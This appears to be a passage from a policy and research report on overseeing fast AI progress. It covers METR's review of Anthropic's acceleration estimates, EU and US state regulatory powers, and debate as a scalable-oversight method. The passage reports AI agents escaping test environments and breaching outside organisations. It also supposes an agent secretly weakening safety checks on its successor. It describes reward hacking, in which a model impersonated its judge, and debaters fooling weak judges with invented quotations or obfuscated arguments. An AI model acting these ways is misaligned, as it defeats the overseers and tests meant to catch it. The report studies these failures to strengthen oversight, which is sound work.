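A public body could read the evidence and keep it confidential, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR, by contrast, saw only what Anthropic chose to show it and had no power to demand more or to order Anthropic to change anything.

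### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic had defined in advance how much acceleration would count as dramatic. The definition belongs to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models, in effect since 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions:

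- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote this threshold and decides whether the company has reached it. It can also change the wording, and did so in April 2026 after readers found the earlier version unclear. Anthropic considered the change minor. A German bank that used its own model to set its capital requirement was in a similar position, but it needed a supervisor to approve the model.

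In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this conclusion in May and found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

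METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the model's record after release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case drew heavily on non-public evidence. The review found a counting error and a gap in the argument, as an outside check should. But METR could confirm the conclusion only because it had other evidence, some of it from earlier work with Anthropic.

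In April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. By August its account had become less clear. Anthropic acknowledged in that month's public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

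An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but no available measurement of research speed can tell the two apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was narrowly accurate, as was Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an existing system, but in both cases readers would have worried more had they known the details. Anthropic did, however, give METR the private version and let it publish this criticism.

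In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That is a reasonable reading, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If progress was unusually slow in METR's comparison period, a doubling by METR's measure could be less than a doubling by Anthropic's. And if AI supplies only 80 percent of the increase, the part due to AI is somewhat less than a doubling. But Anthropic's definition also covers acceleration that the company expects, and METR found nothing likely to hold progress back.

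### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra shows in three steps why a doubling of overall progress implies that AI is making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one means that algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. In general, if overall progress speeds up by a factor k, and compute used to contribute r times as much as algorithms, then algorithmic progress has to speed up by

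k(1 + r) − r.

Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

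If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve takes four times the research labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Researchers also find the easier improvements first. When they work faster, they reach the hard ones sooner and need more labour to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, this would take perhaps 10 times the labour, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. Ten times the labour means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

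The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or of 3. If all of the acceleration is attributed to AI, the first two steps of the derivation give a labour gain of about 2.1 to 2.6 when starting from 1.3, and 16 to 25 when starting from 3. Even before the adjustment for harder problems, the published evidence is therefore consistent with AI being anything from a useful set of tools to the cause of a drastic change in how fast people work.

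Cotra's range of 4 to 9 also assumes equal weights for labour and experiment compute. Greenblatt suggests 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which changes the range only slightly, to between 3.5 and 7.4. If labour had a weight of only one third, the range would be 8 to 27. Cotra also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. METR's finding on compute was about training, so if Anthropic has also given researchers much more compute for experiments, AI need not have contributed as much labour.

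Kwa approached the question from the opposite direction, starting from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the same kind of formula gives a labour gain of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The estimated labour gain stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether or not coding and other work can easily replace each other. But if the new code is nearly twice as wordy as the old, the gain falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with his approach. With Greenblatt's weights, a labour gain of 2.8 would make research and development about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a gain of about 3.5.

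So in Kwa's calculation a doubling takes 3.5 times the labour, while in Cotra's it takes about 10 times. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's steps for training compute and harder problems, which Kwa's calculation leaves out. His figure of 2.8 is also for the spring of 2026, covers only help with coding, and may have been out of date by October.

Cotra finds some support in Anthropic's informal polls, in which staff used emoji votes to report that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a broader survey by METR (2026), published in May, participants reported working about 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures can differ because people can speed up many tasks that were never very important. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x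 more productive* judged even a fourfold gain in labour very unlikely. If METR is right about the doubling, a fourfold gain is now plausible, but the close match between 10 and 12 may be a coincidence.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Overseers have most to fear from acceleration that compounds, in which each better model helps researchers build the next one sooner. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation on this basis leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The research organisation Forethought modelled this kind of loop and found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. In the model, that is enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought also examined limited computing power as a major obstacle, since researchers with ten times as many ideas still have to wait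 to test them.

METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR as finding no obvious obstacles to further acceleration over the next year. That makes compounding a serious possibility, though a year of data from one company is a weak basis for predicting when it would happen or how far it would go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading labs.

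Even without compounding, doubling the rate of progress shortens the time in which an overseer's findings are useful. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the review covers. At twice the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. METR had a small team, the company's cooperation and no legal procedure to follow. Regulators who must give notice, hear objections and defend their decisions in court will usually take longer.

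## How fast the EU AI Act and US state laws can respond

The European Union took more than five years from drafting its AI law to giving officials the power to enforce it on developers of large AI models. California, New York and Illinois moved faster, mostly by requiring developers to disclose what they do. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, an early test of the EU's new powers.

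### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and now power chatbots and AI agents. The EU's two legislative bodies, the Council and the Parliament, each drafted such rules during the negotiations, according to a Council of the EU paper on the two texts.

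These late additions nearly stopped the Act from passing. On 10 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy came out against the Parliament's strict version, which left the law's future uncertain, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. All must document their models, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from independent scientists for the first year. It gained the power to investigate developers, order changes and impose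 fines only on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a later date, August 2027.

The Commission waited 63 months from proposing the AI Act to its first day of enforcement, and about half of that time came after negotiators had reached a deal. Some of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to prepare.

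EU legislators can also move quickly. On 7 May 2026 they agreed on the first amendments to the Act, which took effect less than three months later, on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems as the most consequential change. For stand-alone systems, those rules now start in December 2027. The amendments also banned AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent, so not every change eased the burden on companies. Still, legislators can probably move faster when most of the affected companies want the change.

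### What the Commission can demand, restrict and fine

The European Commission's powers to inspect a model go far beyond what METR had at Anthropic, where the company could refuse any request for data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

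Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

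Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but they take longer. The Commission has to notify the developer of its preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The procedure sets no deadline for a decision. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after the conduct, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

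Expertise may be scarcer than legal power. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By comparison, the FAA office that oversaw only Boeing had about 45 people. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, though its members have other jobs. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

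Most of the Commission's power to restrict a model concerns its sale. A company barred from releasing a model could still use it to build the next one. An order to reduce risk might cover the company's internal use of a model, but only after an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Officials would need to know about an unreleased model before they could evaluate it.

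### The breaches of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* described the breach as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The report came days before the Commission's new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

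By 9 September the Commission had made its first reported use of the new powers. It asked some developers of the most advanced models, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

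In two speeches that month, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not formally accused either company of anything or announced any emergency restriction.

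The Commission had reasons for caution. Its powers were new, a court might examine how it first used them, and a hasty decision could create a bad precedent. But the delay let both companies keep developing models while officials worked out what had gone wrong in the earlier tests.

Officials also relied on the companies to tell them about the breaches. The scientific panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. If the panel is right, the four-month delay covers only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

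The American responses used older, general laws and did not need a statute about AI, but they began after the damage had happened. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October. A nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

### Whether the Act covers testing and internal use

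The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Both breaches happened during testing, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any authority over them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. On this view, an agent that escapes from a test has not gone into service in any ordinary sense. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. The breach there affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

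The Commission's argument is plausible for an accident with victims outside the company. It is much less plausible for AI that improves AI, because most of that work can happen without any model leaving the company. If agents secretly weakened the safety checks on their successor, no model would have escaped, and the EU market would be unaffected until the successor went on sale.

A stronger argument for covering AI research automation rests on the difference between testing a model and using it. Developers test a model to find out what it does, but once engineers rely on it to write code for training the next model, they are using it. Lawyers call this internal deployment, and it can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

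Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act probably covers much internal deployment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.
2. If the company builds its own general-purpose model into that system, an explanatory passage of the Act treats the model as being on the market.
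3. A model needs tools, computing power and access to company code to do useful research, so developers will usually have built it into such a system.

The same explanatory passage complicates this argument because it exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A developer could claim this exception for its research, but the claim would be weak if AI does much of the work of developing the next model the company sells, because that work is essential to the product.

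Location is a more serious problem because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the first step requires use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act could also apply if staff in the EU use the system or its output. A company might avoid meeting either condition by keeping its automated research in the United States.

The scope of the exemption for scientific research is unclear because the Act distinguishes it from research aimed at a product but defines neither. Pistillo draws an analogy to EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process. By this analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, and using AI to improve a company's training methods would be product research. The analogy is imperfect, since physicists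 do science at enormous scale, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next commercial model.

Even on a narrow reading of the Act, some duties apply before a model is released. The EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act, asks developers to assess systemic risks over a model's entire life, including its development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the breaches could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This would help with models headed for the market, but a model that a company never intends to sell could still fall outside the Act, however much research the model does.

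Legislators could settle the question by rewriting the Act's scope. They could have done so in July 2026, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still ties the rules for general-purpose models to placing them on the market.

### Three state laws based on disclosure

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, avoids part of this dispute because it explicitly covers internal use. Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Since January 2026 they have also had to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

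New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $15 million for a company just above that threshold, and much more for the largest developers.

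In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first among the states. An authority can learn from an incident report only that something went wrong, but an audit might find a weak safeguard before it fails, or show that a company has ignored its own published rules.

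California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply with SB 53, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group ARI. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view of SB 53 after its first year. It presents the law as a way to ease what is in effect Collingridge's dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards but must disclose evidence, which the state can then check and use to write better rules. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

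The report also lists what California still needs: more organisations that can evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. These are large gaps in a law meant to produce evidence. Its writers include people with considerable policy experience, though one has since joined Anthropic and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI.

All three laws give authorities more power to obtain information than to stop a developer. None of them requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. If a report reached New York State officials within 72 hours and revealed a dangerous system, they would probably need some other legal basis to halt it. The reporting deadlines also help only if a company notices the incident and agrees that it is serious enough to report. Bills in Congress would give a federal regulator stronger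 powers over frontier AI, but Congress has not passed any of them.

### What a delay costs when progress speeds up

A delay of a given length matters more when the technology is changing faster. If progress runs at k times its earlier rate, a rule that takes L months to act meets

k × L

months of progress at the earlier rate. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so k would be 2. A law that takes 18 months to act would then face as much change as a law used to face in 36 months.

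Eighteen months is a realistic delay because Illinois will have waited roughly that long between signing SB 315 and the start of its audits. The table below also gives results for accelerations of 1.3 and 3, which METR thought possible. The last row is for a future law that takes as long as the AI Act did to go from political deal to enforcement.

| Delay | Calendar time | k = 1.3 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
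|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York | 3 days | 4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 20 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Time between audits in Illinois | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Signing to first audits in Illinois | 18 months | 23 months | 36 months | 54 months |
| Deal to enforcement, as in the EU | 32 months | 42 months | 64 months | 96 months |

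Doubling the speed of AI progress makes a deadline of a few days only slightly less effective, but it weakens a yearly audit far more. By the time auditors return, a company may have replaced both the models they examined and the methods it used to build them.

The formula assumes a constant rate throughout the delay, but METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, partway through the year in which the AI Act's duties applied without enforcement. Two months at the old rate and ten at double that rate produce as much progress as 22 months at the old rate, slightly less than the formula's 24. If the rate is still rising, the formula's figure is too low. For example, if k rose steadily from 2 to 4 over an 18-month delay, it would average 3, and the delay would cover as much progress as 54 months at the old rate.

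AI progress makes some rules obsolete faster than others, so the harm from delay depends a great deal on how legislators word the rule. A duty to report a breach within 72 hours works as well for a strong model as for a weak one. A list of dangerous capabilities or a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated sooner.

### Rules that can change without a new statute

Defenders of these laws can reply that legislatures don't need to pass a statute for each new model. A legislature can set a broad duty, such as reducing systemic risk, and let officials or experts fill in the details later. The breaches offer some support for this, because the AI Act became law two years before they happened and the Commission could still ask about them. Loss of control and cyberattacks were already among the risks developers had to address.

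The EU's code of practice is a good test of this reply because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Developers who sign it must describe how they use a model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems.

The last requirement is especially useful because officials learn about some changes before they happen. Such a report could eliminate the delay in seeing a problem, whatever the value of k. But the outline need only be high-level, and if progress doubled in speed, the six months would contain what used to be a year's worth of progress, so plans may change well before the period ends.

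Under the code, developers should also proceed with a model's development only if its systemic risks are acceptable. In practice the developer judges this first, much as Anthropic decides whether it has reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The Commission can challenge the developer's judgement, but it needs staff and evidence to do so.

A code of practice cannot extend the AI Act. If the Act's research exemption covers internal deployment, rewriting the code will not make the Act apply to a model used only inside a company. Only EU legislators could make that change, and they would then face the pacing problem again.

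California has less room to adapt. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, a state department only recommends changes, and the Legislature has to pass them. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, who answer to voters more directly than a department does, but it means the definitions can change only as fast as the Legislature can pass a law.

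Flexible rules shorten the time it takes to write the law much more than the time it takes to enforce it. When OpenAI disclosed its breach, the EU already imposed a broad duty on systemic risk and had a code that covered automated research, and within days the Commission had powers to investigate. In the months since, it has been requesting documents, reading the replies and deciding whether the Act applies.

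## Debate and weak-to-strong supervision as ways to check a stronger system

The European Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, but its officials may be unable to tell from them whether the model is safe. Scalable oversight is meant to help with such judgements, and its two most thoroughly tested methods are debate and weak-to-strong supervision.

### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a system each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most useful true information. Debate is zero-sum, so over many debates the training reinforces whatever behavior wins.

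Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false story against an opponent who knows just as much and needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, both sides do best by telling the truth convincingly. The judge has to understand only the last point on which the two still disagree, not the whole subject.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to one million. The judge can add, multiply and test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. The right answer is 78,498. Alice, one of the debaters, claims 78,499, and Bob says she is wrong.

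1. Alice has to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. She gives 41,538 up to 500,000 and 36,961 above it. The judge checks that these add up to 78,499.
2. Bob says that the figure for the upper half is wrong. Alice has to split that half again, and Bob again picks the part with the error.
3. After about 20 splits, only the number 999,997 remains. Alice has counted it as prime. Bob replies that it is 757 × 1,321, the judge multiplies, and Bob wins.

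Alice could choose where to put her extra prime, but she could not get rid of it. The judge caught the lie with about 20 additions and one multiplication.

Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. PSPACE is almost certainly much larger than the set of problems that the judge could solve alone or whose solutions the judge could check, as with a completed sudoku. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge always gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, because people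 make mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which a small program judged debates about handwritten digits, with no people or language involved. The judge had to recognise a digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debater arguing for the false digit had to name it in advance. When that debater could switch digits during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4 percent.

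*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes amplification and recursive reward modelling as ways to split an evaluation into parts that people can supervise and recombine. In amplification, a person splits a difficult question into smaller ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer alone, so it can help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues expect amplification to be about as powerful in theory as debate. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to assess work they could not assess unaided, and their assessments train the next system. Neither method works if the parts are as hard to judge as the whole.

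### Debates before human judges

The first experiments with language models gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and co-authors found that debate made a judge more accurate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and co-authors at Google DeepMind found that debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered alone on mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could see in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. An official with full access to a developer's records would be in the position of Kenton's judges, able to see everything but with no easy way to assess it.

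Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) set a harder test by letting people consult a capable model that was free to recommend the answer it favoured. In two studies, people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. This is a serious objection to debate as a practical tool, at least while the model is usually right and has no reason to mislead, but an overseer of self-improving AI cannot assume either condition.

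People seem to correct false beliefs after reading a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror-image life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

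Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. People who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The consultant also argued for the false statement in half the sessions, which leaves the objection in *Confirmation bias* unanswered.

Combining several people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. In a separate experiment, having people talk after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. Only 27.6 percent of judgements were that confident, so an overseer who trusted only those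 would need another way to decide the rest.

### Debates before AI judges

If AI agents do most of a company's research, people won't have time to judge a debate about every change. AI judges could, but Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Panels of AI judges had a further weakness when every judge was a copy of the same model. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a false belief, then had panels of seven discuss each case. In panels of copies, 16.5 percent of the judges who held a correct minority view gave it up, while only 8.6 percent of those with an incorrect minority view switched to the correct one. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 11.1 percent giving up a correct minority view and 27.8 percent correcting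 an incorrect one. A company that uses seven copies of one model therefore gets much less protection than it might expect from seven judges.

Elasky and colleagues tried to predict when debate will help an AI judge. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In three pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. There was no significant difference in the other two.

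In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But the improvement is encouraging because it came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

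### Training systems to debate

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it based on the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking.

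Without a critic, it did so quickly. The model began to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did this in almost every answer. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 percent, against 72.6 percent without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed

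(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent

of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra points, since an overseer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also ran a mild test of sabotage by instructing the model to give wrong answers. The debate reward overrode the instruction, and the model ended up solving the problems about as well as usual. A model that had learned to deceive during its earlier training might be harder to correct.

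Other results count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every debate simply by writing more, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. That limit also keeps critics from fully explaining some real errors. When the judge was weakened further, critics invented quotations and accused correct solvers of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues now think that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules prevent it.

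The test also used mathematics, where researchers could compare every verdict with a known answer. Judging whether an AI research agent has secretly weakened a safety test is much messier. The judge came from the same model family as the debaters, so they may share blind spots.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the dispute about primes because he could always tell, by counting, which half contained the error. A cleverer liar would choose an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Suppose Alice has written a large program with a hidden fault and argues that it is safe because each of its 100 modules is safe. Bob has good reason to think that something is wrong but can't say where. Whichever module he challenges is probably fine, so he will probably lose the debate.

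This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that it arose on its own in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), let an honest debater succeed with a manageable amount of computing, even against a liar with vastly more. But the debaters had to write out their whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting every part in detail.

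Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by changing who picks the point of dispute. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability of each. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither can locate the fault, Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so her argument fails.

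In the software example, Bob could give each module a 99 percent chance of being safe. If the modules are independent, the chance that all 100 are safe is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent,

which is far too low to accept the program. But the same estimates would also defeat Alice if her program were perfect and she could not prove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this cost. They guarantee success for an honest prover only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. She might provide many overlapping tests, for example, so that doubts about any one of them hardly matter. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. It still protects the judge from false claims.

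That protection requires a problem that breaks down into pieces a person can judge correctly. Bob also needs roughly as much computing power as Alice, and he wins on average, not every time. The proof applies to debaters who have already found good strategies, and in 2018 Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed training would find such strategies.

Three of the present authors found and corrected a mistake in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem. Her caution seems right, because although the protocol shows what an honest prover would have to supply, developers may find it hard to produce stable arguments about the safety of a complex system.

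### Learning from a weaker teacher

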